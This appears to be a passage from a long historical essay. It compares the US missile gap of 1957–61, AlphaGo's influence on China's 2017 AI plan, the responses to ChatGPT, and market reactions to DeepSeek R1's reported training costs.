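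Each service's forecast suited its budget interests. In the August 1960 estimate, the Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have 700 ICBMs by mid-1963, a number that would help justify the large missile force it wanted. The Army and Navy, which were competing with the Air Force for money, expected 200. Dulles chose 400. The services and departments attached 36 dissenting footnotes to the estimate.

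The Army and Navy estimates came closest to the true number of Soviet missiles, though perhaps partly by luck. Their accuracy does not show that they were less biased, since both services had the same evidence as the others and an interest in a low number. Other analysts discounted their figures because of that interest, and because the head of Navy intelligence had doubted for years that the Soviets had an atomic bomb at all.

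The armed services' interests explain the differences between the forecasts better than they explain why all of them were too high. Even the lowest forecast for mid-1963 was more than twice the later count of 91 launchers, and the CIA, which had no missiles to buy, also expected far too many. The assumption that Soviet leaders wanted a large force quickly caused more of the error, because almost everybody shared it.

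The Air Force kept its high estimate longest. In September 1961, when the other agencies had lowered their estimates to between 10 and 25 launchers, the Air Force's intelligence chief still believed the Soviets had about 50. He argued that the SS-6 had been ready for more than 18 months, that the Soviets were still firing it, and that they could have adapted newer launch pads to take it. He also argued that the USSR's "aggressive foreign policy" indicated a substantial missile force, though a country with few missiles might also behave aggressively if it hoped to conceal how few it had.

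### The Gaither report and the 1960 election

In April 1957, six months before Sputnik, the NSC commissioned several studies of whether the government should build shelters against nuclear attack. One of them, by the Security Resources Panel under H. Rowan Gaither, grew into a general review of defence that drew on more than ninety people, according to the State Department. The panel presented its report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), to Eisenhower and the NSC on 7 November, four days after the launch of Sputnik 2. The report was secret, but its warnings soon leaked to the newspapers.

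The panel warned that by 1959 the Soviets might be able to attack with ICBMs, and that SAC would be "almost completely vulnerable" to them. It called the next two years critical and wanted 19 billion dollars more for weapons over five years and 25 billion for civil defence.

SAC's bombers stood on a small number of known airfields, so perhaps 100 accurate missiles could have destroyed most of them. Keeping some crews ready to take off within minutes, as the panel recommended, made sense whether the Soviets had 100 missiles or 500. A programme to match the Soviets missile for missile depended much more on getting the number right. According to Kaplan, the Air Force chose among the remedies by their effect on its budget. It favoured dispersing the bombers and flying airborne patrols, which required more planes and more flying, and resisted building concrete shelters for the planes it already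 had.

Experts outside the government could not easily check the number. RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, stopped receiving national estimates after 1958 and then saw only the Air Force's figures or SAC's. Its analysts tested whether their conclusions would hold if the Soviets had 250 or 150 missiles instead of the expected 500. They didn't know that some agencies were forecasting only 50 for mid-1961. RAND's Albert Wohlstetter built his influential 1959 article "The Delicate Balance of Terror" on this work. He explicitly denied that the number of missiles on each side was what mattered, but his argument that SAC was in danger still required the Soviets to have many.

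Thomas Lanphier, a former aide to Senator Stuart Symington, now worked for Convair, the maker of the Atlas missile. He told Symington that the CIA was missing Soviet tests. In August 1958 the two men took the claim to Dulles, whose staff investigated and confirmed that they knew of only six ICBM tests. Lanphier thought six was impossibly few for a country about to deploy 100 missiles, since Convair needed at least twenty tests before it could call a missile ready. His reasoning was sound, but the low count could also mean that the Soviets were not about to deploy 100, a conclusion that Dulles and his staff took many months to reach.

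Eisenhower was calmer partly because he had asked what became of the bomber gap. His staff secretary reviewed the old estimates and reported that they had depended on the assumption that there was a second factory.

In the 1960 campaign Senator John Kennedy blamed the administration for letting the gap develop. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* (1981), by an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), defends him as "merely reflecting" the intelligence estimates of the time. That defence holds for claims about the future, since the official forecasts for 1961 showed the Soviets well ahead of American plans, but not for claims that the Soviets already had a large lead. In August 1960 most of the intelligence agencies agreed that the Soviets had only about 10 ICBMs deployed. That April, a working group that included the NSA and the military services had not been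 able to confirm any operational site outside the test range.

Stoertz argued in 1968 that the estimates "contributed" to the crisis "but they did not cause it". He blamed public comparisons with American programmes and the run of Soviet successes from the summer of 1957, which impressed estimators, politicians and the public. The agencies neither made those comparisons nor published their estimates. He had a good case, since Khrushchev's boasts and the Sputniks would have worried people without any secret forecast. But Stoertz was defending work he had taken part in, and he conceded that people on both sides of the public argument used the estimates. Without the figure of 500, Symington and RAND would still have feared Soviet missiles, but they would have had much less to base their calculations on.

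### How the question closed

The best chance in 1960 of settling whether there was a missile gap ended on 1 May, when the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers's U-2. His planned route would have taken him over two real missile complexes, Plesetsk and Yur'ya. Eisenhower ended the flights over the Soviet Union, and in October the head of the CIA's missile task force wrote that he could not yet foresee a breakthrough.

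In February 1958 Eisenhower approved Corona, a secret programme of satellites that photographed the ground and dropped the film back to earth. The first thirteen attempts failed to bring back any pictures of the Soviet Union. The fourteenth, in August 1960, produced more usable photography than all 24 U-2 flights over the country, though the pictures were less sharp. Corona was part of the American response to the Soviet missile and space programmes, so the alarm that inflated estimates of Soviet missiles also helped to fund the satellites that corrected them.

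Other evidence came from an accident and a spy. On 24 October 1960 a missile exploded at the Tyuratam test range. Moscow Radio announced that the commander of the Soviet missile forces had died in an air crash. CIA analysts noticed an unusual number of flights into Tyuratam from the following day and a three-month halt in tests, and gradually worked out that a new type of ICBM had blown up on its first trial. If the Soviets were already testing a replacement, they had less reason to deploy the SS-6 in large numbers. In the spring of 1961 Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's great ICBM programme hardly existed.

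When the agencies cut their forecast in June 1961, they still could not tell whether they had found few sites because few existed or because they had not looked in the right places. Better photographs that summer showed that there were few. By September the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were likely to be, and had found three complexes under construction and two more possible ones. If there had been 25 complexes scattered at random and the photographs had covered half of the area, the chance of finding five or fewer would have been about one in 500.

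The new estimate, of 21 September 1961, still overstated how many long-range missile launchers the Soviets had, but it correctly forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963. It also confirmed that they had some 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. The agencies had therefore badly misjudged the threat to the United States, though they had been roughly right about the threat to its allies. On 25 September the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had promoted the missile gap for years, published the estimate's main conclusion in the *Washington Post*.

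### What outlasted the correction

Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had already told reporters on 6 February 1961 that there was no missile gap. He thought the briefing was private, but the reporters printed his remark, and Kennedy said that it was too early to judge. McNamara turned out to be right, but he had gone further than the intelligence agencies would. In his note, dated eight days after the briefing, Kent admitted that nobody knew how many ICBMs the Soviets had.

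The US government announced the correction on 21 October 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that even after a Soviet surprise attack the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets had used. He meant Khrushchev to understand that the Americans now knew his boasts were false.

In March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress to speed up the Minuteman, a new ICBM housed in underground silos, and the Polaris submarine missile. Robinson (2024), in *Don't Mind the Missile Gap*, writes that Kennedy was surprised to learn that the United States had the lead and "went ahead with his planned defense build-up anyway", justifying it as a hedge against any future imbalance. By 1967 the Air Force had 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

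The gap was only one reason for the 1,000 missiles. Eisenhower had started the Minuteman programme, and the Air Force had asked for several thousand missiles. A surprise attack could not easily destroy solid-fuel missiles in silos, so they answered the Gaither panel's worry better than bombers on runways did. But politicians had spent three years promising to close a gap, and by the time it disappeared, contracts and military plans for closing it were in place. Readers of the September estimate had no comparable reason to campaign for fewer missiles.

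### Was the build-up a mistake?

The political scientist Charles Glaser uses the term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that is "poorly matched" to a state's security environment. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl apply it to the missile gap in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in July 2022. They argue that the United States sprinted to build ICBMs in a race that its opponent was hardly running. In 1961, they write, the Soviets had four ICBMs and the Americans about forty. (They take the figure of four from a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst, who attributes it to that year's national estimate. The September estimate itself says 10 to 25 launchers, though the later count does give four.)

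The Soviet Union turned out to have only four missiles, so the American rush to catch up was poorly matched to the actual threat. But Eisenhower's officials could act only on what they knew, and in 1958 they could not rule out 500 Soviet missiles by 1961. A new missile force takes years to build, so if they had waited for proof and the forecast had been right, they would have had no time to respond.

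This defence depends on how likely a gap seemed and how bad it would have been to meet one unprepared. Suppose that meeting a real gap unprepared would be 10 times as bad as the burden of a build-up. Building is then justified whenever the chance of a gap is above 10%. An official who put the chance at 30% in 1959 was right to build, and one who put it at 3% in October 1961 should have stopped. But many people would say that being unprepared for a nuclear attack is far more than 10 times as bad. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and an official would build almost regardless of what the photographs showed. The calculation leaves out the possibility that the other side will respond by building more.

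The case for hedging was therefore much weaker after September 1961. The agencies now wrote that the Soviets could add 100 or more launchers a year from about 1963 only if they began a major construction programme within the next year, and that American intelligence would probably detect such a programme. A launch complex took 18 months to two years to build, so the United States would have had some warning and could have kept its factories ready without deciding at once how many missiles to buy.

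Kennedy's supporters can reply that the Soviets did eventually build a large force, as Penkovsky had warned they would. By about 1970 they had more ICBMs than the United States. The hedge may therefore have been wise, but the Soviets may equally have been responding to the 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the missile counts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### From missiles to AI

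Belfield and Ruhl use the missile gap to question talk of an AI race with China. Their other main case is the atomic bomb. Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build one feared that Nazi Germany would do so first, but by June 1942 the German leadership had decided against an all-out effort. Belfield and Ruhl concede that the scientists were "surely right" to press ahead that year, given how little they knew. The lesson of the two cases is therefore that a government can be right to race, but should find out what its rival is doing and be willing to slow down once it knows.

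They also claim that the missile sprint brought ICBMs sooner, and that better intelligence could have delayed them. This is harder to accept, because the United States was already developing the Atlas and spending heavily on ballistic missiles before Sputnik. A correct estimate in 1958 might have led to a smaller or slower buildup, but probably not to a world without ICBMs.

Belfield and Ruhl expect false alarms to be a greater danger with AI, because software is harder to verify than traditional weapons. They cite the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who argues that a country can easily fake progress in AI and so push its rivals into expensive attempts to copy abilities that may be unachievable. Khrushchev's boasts worked similarly, but the Americans could eventually count his launchers because they were large and stayed in place. Satellite photographs cannot show how capable an AI model is.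 The danger of fakery is greatest for systems that a government or company keeps to itself, since rivals can test a released model themselves.

In 2022, Belfield and Ruhl argued that fears of an "AI gap" were exaggerated, pointing to the lead of the United States and its allies in computer chips, influential research and skilled researchers. These were reasonable measures, but like the factory floor space of the 1950s, they describe what a country could do more than what it has done. Such evidence can lead to overestimates or underestimates, and an American lead in 2022 is weak evidence of a lead several years later.

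They mainly recommend gathering intelligence vigorously before joining a race. The United States did so in the missile case, but the first usable photographs came two and a half years after Corona was approved, and a reliable count took another year. Kennedy asked Congress to speed up the Minuteman six months before that count was ready.

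## ChatGPT: what it revealed and what it set in motion

On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on the web as a free "research preview". Anyone who opened an account could type a question and get an answer in fluent prose. Within six months Google and several Chinese companies had released rivals, and OpenAI's chief executive had discussed AI regulation with a Senate subcommittee. Yet researchers had known almost everything about the underlying technology for months or years.

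### What researchers already had

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model that continues a text by predicting the next word. Developers could apply for access through a programming interface from June, and the company dropped the waiting list in November 2021. GPT-3 wrote well but was awkward to use because it had learned to continue texts rather than follow instructions. It might respond to a question with a list of similar questions.

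OpenAI's InstructGPT paper of March 2022 described a remedy. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of requests, and the company trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, it trained the language model to give answers that the second model would score highly. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, so this training made the answers more useful than a hundredfold increase in size did.

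The company then applied similar methods to a newer family of models, GPT-3.5. It released one of them, text-davinci-003, to developers on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT came out.

OpenAI made ChatGPT by training a GPT-3.5 model on dialogue, including many conversations in which trainers wrote both sides. Users could now ask follow-up questions or tell the model it had made a mistake, and they no longer had to pay or learn to use a tool built for programmers. Jan Leike, who worked on the training methods at OpenAI, told *MIT Technology Review* in March 2023 that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than earlier models, and that developers had had the same basic models for almost a year. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had said in January that its techniques were not particularly innovative, though he thought the product well made. Leike had every reason to play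 up his own company's product, so his assessment is harder to discount than that of LeCun, who worked for a competitor.

### What the release taught the experts

OpenAI's researchers did not foresee how popular ChatGPT would be. John Schulman, one of the company's founders, said that he had expected it to gain a following but not to become so mainstream. SCSP's *The Generative AI Moment*, from a Washington think tank, counts 100 million users six months after the release, and notes that personal computers took nearly a decade from the first IBM PC to reach that number. (The comparison flatters ChatGPT, since a computer cost thousands of dollars and an account cost nothing. On the other hand, analysts at the bank UBS thought it had reached 100 million monthly users after only two months.)

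Experts also learned that a company could release such a system widely and keep it online, which had been in real doubt. People used ChatGPT even though it made things up. Two weeks before ChatGPT's release, Meta had published Galactica, a model for scientific writing, and withdrawn the public demonstration after three days because it made up plausible nonsense. Google had announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but had not opened it to the general public as a product. In December 2022, its managers told employees that wrong answers would harm Google's reputation more than a start-up's.

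A Google engineer who had talked to LaMDA learned almost nothing from ChatGPT about whether a machine could hold a conversation. ChatGPT was much stronger evidence that the public would tolerate a chatbot that was often wrong, and that a competitor would risk releasing one. People who had never tried a language model also learned about the technology itself.

Someone who had used ChatGPT could still underestimate how far the technology had come. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, a considerably stronger model, in August 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, so only the small group who had seen it knew that ChatGPT was already out of date.

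### iPhone, Netscape or Sputnik

Many of the comparisons people made in 2023 were with commercial products. The Star's *Can AI give China the upper hand to surpass the US* (2023) reported talk of AI's "iPhone moment". In *The A.I. meteor is coming, and we are not prepared*, Shontell (2023) preferred Netscape Navigator, the browser that introduced many people to the web in the 1990s. Both comparisons describe a product that opens a market, which can happen without any country having fallen behind.

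Others did see a contest between countries. In January 2023 Gordon (2023) wrote *ChatGPT is a salvo in a growing generative A.I. 'arms race'* from Hong Kong, where he couldn't try the program because OpenAI did not offer it there or in mainland China. *Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams, 2025) treats ChatGPT and the first American controls on chip exports to China as two "earthquakes" that began a new era of competition. The controls came first, on 7 October 2022, so the American government was already treating AI as a contest with China before ChatGPT came out, when most voters had never used a chatbot.

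If ChatGPT was a Sputnik moment for any country, it was for China, because a rival had done something Chinese companies had not. A year after the release, the journalist Che Pan wrote that China had been competitive with the United States during the 2010s, and ahead in fields such as facial recognition, but was still trying to catch up with ChatGPT. Some Chinese experts and investors instead called it a "moon landing" moment, according to Jiang in *ChatGPT is a 'moon landing' moment for AI, Chinese experts say*. The Sputnik label had already been used for an American-owned system's earlier success at the board game Go.

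### AlphaGo and China's plan of 2017

AlphaGo was a Go-playing program from DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's top-ranked player, by three to nil. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google's business in China, called the second match China's Sputnik moment in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. He notes that the central government issued an ambitious AI plan less than two months after the match. He concedes, in a passage the Asia Society reprinted, that the excitement "didn't quite rival" the American reaction to Sputnik.

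The State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The goal was for China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about 150 billion dollars) a year. Laskai, in *Beijing's AI Strategy*, put the industry at around 10 billion yuan at the time, so the target meant hundredfold growth in 13 years.

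The match against Ke Jie came too late to have prompted this plan. The State Council had completed the text by 8 July (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017), six weeks after the match ended. Elsa Kania, a specialist in Chinese military technology, reports in The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018) that by July 2016, ten months before Ke played, the central authorities had approved the drafting of a new AI plan. Kania's article and Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) both show that other preparations began even earlier.

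| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The search company Baidu founds an institute for deep learning |
| 2015 | Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, proposes a state-funded "China Brain" project |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Ministries issue a three-year AI plan under the "Internet Plus" programme |
| By July 2016 | Central authorities approve the drafting of a national AI plan |
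| December 2016 | Pan Yunhe publishes his case for "AI 2.0" |
| February or May 2017 | The government adds "AI 2.0" to its list of scientific megaprojects |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council releases the national plan |

The match against Lee Sedol took place about four months before the decision of July 2016, so it could have prompted it. According to Ding, two professors who advised on the plan called AlphaGo's success a "Sputnik moment" that made officials reconsider their AI strategy at once. The Hoover Institution is more careful, writing that worry about Western AI prompted the decision "to some extent" and that early American steps towards a national AI strategy added to it.

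AlphaGo had much less influence on the content of the plan. The drafters built on earlier research led by Pan Yunhe, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) recommended work on five subjects: intelligence based on big data, the collective intelligence of crowds, systems that combine text with images and sound, systems that combine people with machines, and autonomous machines. All five appear in the summary of the 2017 plan in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017). Pan mentioned AlphaGo but argued mainly from the spread of sensors and mobile devices and from the needs of Chinese cities and factories. The drafters therefore already had a detailed proposal, much as American officials had in the policy window of 1958.

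Several groups also had their own reasons to want a plan. Baidu's Li had asked for state investment a year before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, and was willing to take military money. The Ministry of Science and Technology was losing influence to other agencies, and Laskai reads the plan partly as its attempt to win some back, as do Creemers and colleagues. Creemers thinks the drafters included some passages only to keep parts of the bureaucracy happy. He also denies that the plan was a moonshot, because it had no single clear goal.

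In the Chinese text of the three-year plan of May 2016, *“互联网+”人工智能三年行动实施方案*, the ministries presented it as a way to carry out a State Council directive from 2015. Its timing can mislead, because it came out two months after Lee Sedol's defeat and so looks like a reaction to it. Synced (2020) reports that a paper by Chinese AI researchers dates the national plan itself "2015–2030". This could mean that work on the national plan began before either match, though a date range in a paper is thin evidence.

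AlphaGo probably persuaded Chinese leaders to adopt a national AI plan sooner and give it more weight. They would probably have adopted one anyway, since many ministries, cities and companies were already working on AI. Ding calls it a myth that China's AI planning began in July 2017, and notes that Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund the month before. The German research institute MERICS has the best long-run measure of official interest. Its *Artificial Intelligence* shows the share of Chinese party and state documents that mention AI rising consistently from 2015 and reaching 9% in 2024. A single shock seems unlikely to explain a steady rise that began before the first match, although annual figures could hide a jump that lasted a few months.

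Investment also rose earlier than Kai-Fu Lee's account suggests. He writes that Chinese investors responded to the government's call in 2017, when they supplied 48% of the world's venture funding for AI. But the plan came out more than halfway through that year, and Ding reports that Chinese AI companies had received more money in 2014–16 than in all the years before.

Kai-Fu Lee also picked the less informative of AlphaGo's two matches, the one against Ke Jie in May 2017. Kania writes that AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at least a decade earlier than experts had expected a machine to master Go, so even specialists learned a good deal from the 2016 match. Before the 2017 match, AlphaGo had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals, including Ke. Someone who gave it a 95% chance of winning the match would have gained only 0.07 bits of information from the win. Newsweek (2019) dates the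 field's key papers to a decade before the match, so most of the underlying science wasn't new either.

The second match also did less than the first to create common knowledge. In Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race*, Ding calls the first match a watershed because people all over China could watch it, and he cites search data from Baidu. Chinese authorities banned live coverage of the second match. Ke's match may have got the label because his nationality and the plan that followed make a better story.

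According to the South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, people soon began to call the plan a new Sputnik moment for Washington. The plan was itself a government's response to a shock, and it had now become a shock to another government, even though much of it described work already under way.

### The race to release

Google had less to learn from ChatGPT than almost any other company, because its own researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, in 2017. But its managers reportedly declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release. *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023) describes how Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, promised investors that Google would release its latest AI "very soon", and launched a test version of a chatbot called Bard a few days later, on 6 February 2023. An advertisement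 for Bard contained an error about a space telescope, and when reporters pointed it out, Google's parent company lost about 100 billion dollars of market value in a day. The week before, *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) had suggested that the contest might last a decade.

Microsoft's role in the race was only partly a response to ChatGPT. In January 2023 it announced a further investment in OpenAI, which the press put at 10 billion dollars, and in February it added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. But it had first invested in 2019, and in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that talks about more funding were advanced. The release probably made the deal more attractive, and it certainly drew more attention to it.

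*China's ChatGPT Fever* (Zhang, 2023) reported in February that all of China's large technology companies were working on a chatbot, that a founder of the delivery company Meituan had come out of retirement to build a Chinese OpenAI, and that Beijing's city government was planning support for domestic models. Baidu launched its Ernie chatbot in March, and Alibaba and Kunlun followed in April. By 3 May almost all the major companies had announced something similar, according to *The ChatGPT Rush Hastens China's Race in Artificial Intelligence* (Shan and Chua, 2023). They could move this fast because they had already been working on the technology. Baidu had been training language models under the name Ernie since 2019 and, like Google, had much of the technology before ChatGPT gave it a reason to hurry.

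Chinese officials wanted domestic chatbots but did not want the public using an American one. The Georgetown Security Studies Review reports that on 22 February 2023 regulators told Alibaba and Tencent not to offer access to ChatGPT, and told companies to notify the government before launching anything like it. Tencent had already been removing related apps from WeChat. *ChatGPT's rise has China scrambling to catch up* (Gordon, 2023) reports that by August 2023 the Chinese government was both restricting chatbots and pressing to catch up with the United States.

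Nearly all of this is still in place in late 2026. Google renamed Bard as Gemini in 2024 and uses that name for its leading models. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft kept a stake of about 27%. Alibaba's April 2023 chatbot began its Qwen series of models, which developers use worldwide.

### The calls for caution

Americans became more worried about AI in the months after ChatGPT's release, rather than immediately. The Pew Research Center has asked national samples of adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In 2021, 37% said yes, compared with 38% in mid-December 2022, two weeks after the release, and 52% in August 2023. The last two surveys each covered about 11,000 adults, so the rise between them is far too large to be chance, but they can't show what caused it. Many people had not heard of ChatGPT in December. By August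 they had heard about it, GPT-4 and months of warnings from well-known scientists. As with Sputnik, worry increased after people had been hearing about the danger for some time.

Two open letters carried many of these warnings. On 22 March 2023, eight days after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. It gathered more than 30,000 signatures. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Many signatories had held these views for years but found an audience only after ChatGPT, although GPT-4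 arguably provided more of the evidence.

Legislators also began to talk about AI more. Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 counted 1,247 mentions of the term in legislative proceedings around the world in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023, a rise of 74%. Over the same period, the number of AI-related bills in the US Congress rose from 88 to 181. Neither increase isolates the effect of ChatGPT. The American one probably exaggerates it, because a new Congress began in January 2023 and members reintroduce many old bills at the start of each Congress.

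On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. Congress held more hearings and private forums that year but did not create a licensing system, and it has still not passed a general law on AI safety.

On 30 October 2023 President Biden, acting without Congress, signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time. His staff could build on earlier work, including a White House list of AI principles published in October 2022 and risk-management guidelines that Congress had ordered in 2020. The reporting rule was newer and owed more to the events of 2023.

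In November 2023 the British government opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States also set up institutes to test new models. The summit probably wouldn't have happened that year without ChatGPT, because no government had proposed anything like it before the release.

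ChatGPT changed the course of regulation already under way in the EU and China. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and member states were discussing general-purpose models before November 2022. After ChatGPT, the European Parliament pressed for stricter duties on companies that built such models. In 2022, Chinese regulators had opened a registry for recommendation algorithms, which MERICS describes as the origin of the licensing system later used for language models. They had also issued rules on AI-generated images, audio and text five days before ChatGPT came out. Their rules for public chatbots took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after the release.

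The cautious response to ChatGPT has faded more in the United States than elsewhere. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, and no laboratory observed the proposed six-month pause. The British institute still tests new models, though the government has renamed it the AI Security Institute. Other countries have continued the summits, with less attention to catastrophic risk. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. In China, companies must still register a chatbot with the authorities before offering it to the public.

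## DeepSeek R1: what was new, what was known and what it was used to argue for

On Monday 27 January 2025, shares in Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train AI, fell by about 17%. The news report *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) called it the largest one-day loss of market value in history. Investors were reacting to R1, an open-weight model from DeepSeek, one of the Chinese companies that had hurried to catch up after ChatGPT came out two years earlier. R1 had already been public for a week, and the low training cost that worried investors most had been public for a month.

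### The month before the crash

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, in 2023. In May 2024 it released V2, a language model priced so low that Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies soon cut their own prices. V2 already had two features that made its successors cheap. It used a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the model's parameters are used for each token (a word or piece of a word). It also saved memory by compressing the stored record of text it had already processed.

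In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a "reasoning" model that works through a long chain of steps before it answers. On 20 November DeepSeek put a preview of R1 online and claimed mathematics scores similar to o1-preview's. On 26 December it released V3, a general model without the long reasoning, and published a training cost of $5.576 million. That day Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, called this "a joke of a budget". DeepSeek also disclosed in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it had used its R1 models to help train V3. By New Year an attentive reader knew that DeepSeek had cheaply trained a model close to the leading American ones and had a reasoning model on the way.

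DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump took office and a public holiday when American stock markets were closed. Taboga (2026) finds in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after figures on the app's popularity and outside analyses had circulated.

Part of this delay is easy to justify. DeepSeek had reported its own scores, and companies tend to present their own results favourably. On the day of the release, investors did not yet have the results from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. By 24 January, those votes had put R1 level with o1 in first place, after an adjustment for writing style.

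But the votes concerned R1's quality, and nobody had since confirmed the cost figure. Public awareness of DeepSeek had changed much more. According to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, its app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's store by Monday, a ranking anyone could look up. On Sunday the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had posted that "DeepSeek-R1 is AI's Sputnik moment", and Hetzner (2025) reported the post before the market opened, in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*.

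An investor who began to doubt the forecasts for chip sales in December had little reason to sell while everyone else was buying, because a share is worth what others will pay for it. By Monday morning he could expect the others to sell. Chwe's account of common knowledge therefore fits the timing well. A simpler explanation is that few fund managers had read a technical report published the day after Christmas. We can't tell from share prices which explanation matters more.

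Many communities on the social network Bluesky also began discussing R1 at nearly the same time, which is why Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026) chose it as their case study in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*. They collected posts from 17 communities, from AI researchers to marine biologists.

### What the 5.6 million dollars covered

DeepSeek calculated its figure by multiplying the 2.788 million chip-hours used to train V3 by an assumed rental price of 2 dollars an hour. This gives an estimate of what the final training run would have cost somebody who rented the chips. The training took about eight weeks on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules.

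DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 left out earlier research and trial runs, as the company's report stated. It also left out salaries and the purchase of the chips. V3's last stage of training looks especially cheap, at 5,000 chip-hours or 10,000 dollars, partly because DeepSeek had already paid to develop R1, the model that V3 learned from.

A few days after the crash, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, the best-known attempt to put the training-cost figure in context. It cites reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H800's generation, worth about a billion dollars. Amodei could not confirm the number, but if it is right, the company's chips cost roughly 180 times as much as the training run.

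Many people then attached V3's cost to R1. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, gives R1 a reported training cost of under 6 million dollars. DeepSeek published the cost of training R1 on top of V3 only in September 2025, in a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It was 147,000 chip-hours, or 294,000 dollars. Added to V3's cost, that makes 5.87 million dollars, so the popular number was about right for the final training runs, although nobody outside the company could have known that in January.

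A worse mistake was to compare this number with the billions that American companies were spending in total. One side of the comparison was a single training run, and the other included data centres, research and many models. (The missile gap had rested on a similar mismatch, between what Soviet factories could build and what the United States planned to buy.)

### Whether V3 was ahead of the trend

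Amodei argued that V3's cost was about what one should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by a factor of about four each year. American models of similar quality were nearly a year older, so a new model should cost a third to a quarter as much. He also judged V3 to be worse than those models, by a margin equivalent to about a factor of two in training cost. Together these estimates suggest that V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as the American models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". V3 was cheaper than the trend only if Sonnet cost more than about $45 million, which is eight times V3's cost.

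Amodei was defending his company against a competitor and did not publish Sonnet's exact cost, so his conclusion is worth checking against other models. Taboga quotes Stanford University's estimate that GPT-4 cost 79 million dollars to train, about 14 times as much as V3. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year. At that rate, it would have fallen by a factor of 13 in the 28 months between the end of GPT-4's training and V3's release. The match is rough, because V3 was also a better model than the original GPT-4 and ran on newer chips, but it supports Amodei's conclusion.

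V3 looks more impressive beside Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the leading American open-weight model, which came out five months earlier. Meta reported using 30.8 million chip-hours to train it, eleven times DeepSeek's total, yet DeepSeek reported better results for V3. On Amodei's trend, five months of progress should have reduced the chip-hours needed by less than half. Most of the difference probably comes from one design choice. Llama used all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, about eleven times as many as V3, which used 37 billion of its 671 billion. Both models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens. DeepSeek was therefore well ahead of Meta, the best American company that published its methods, but perhaps not ahead of the companies that kept theirs secret.

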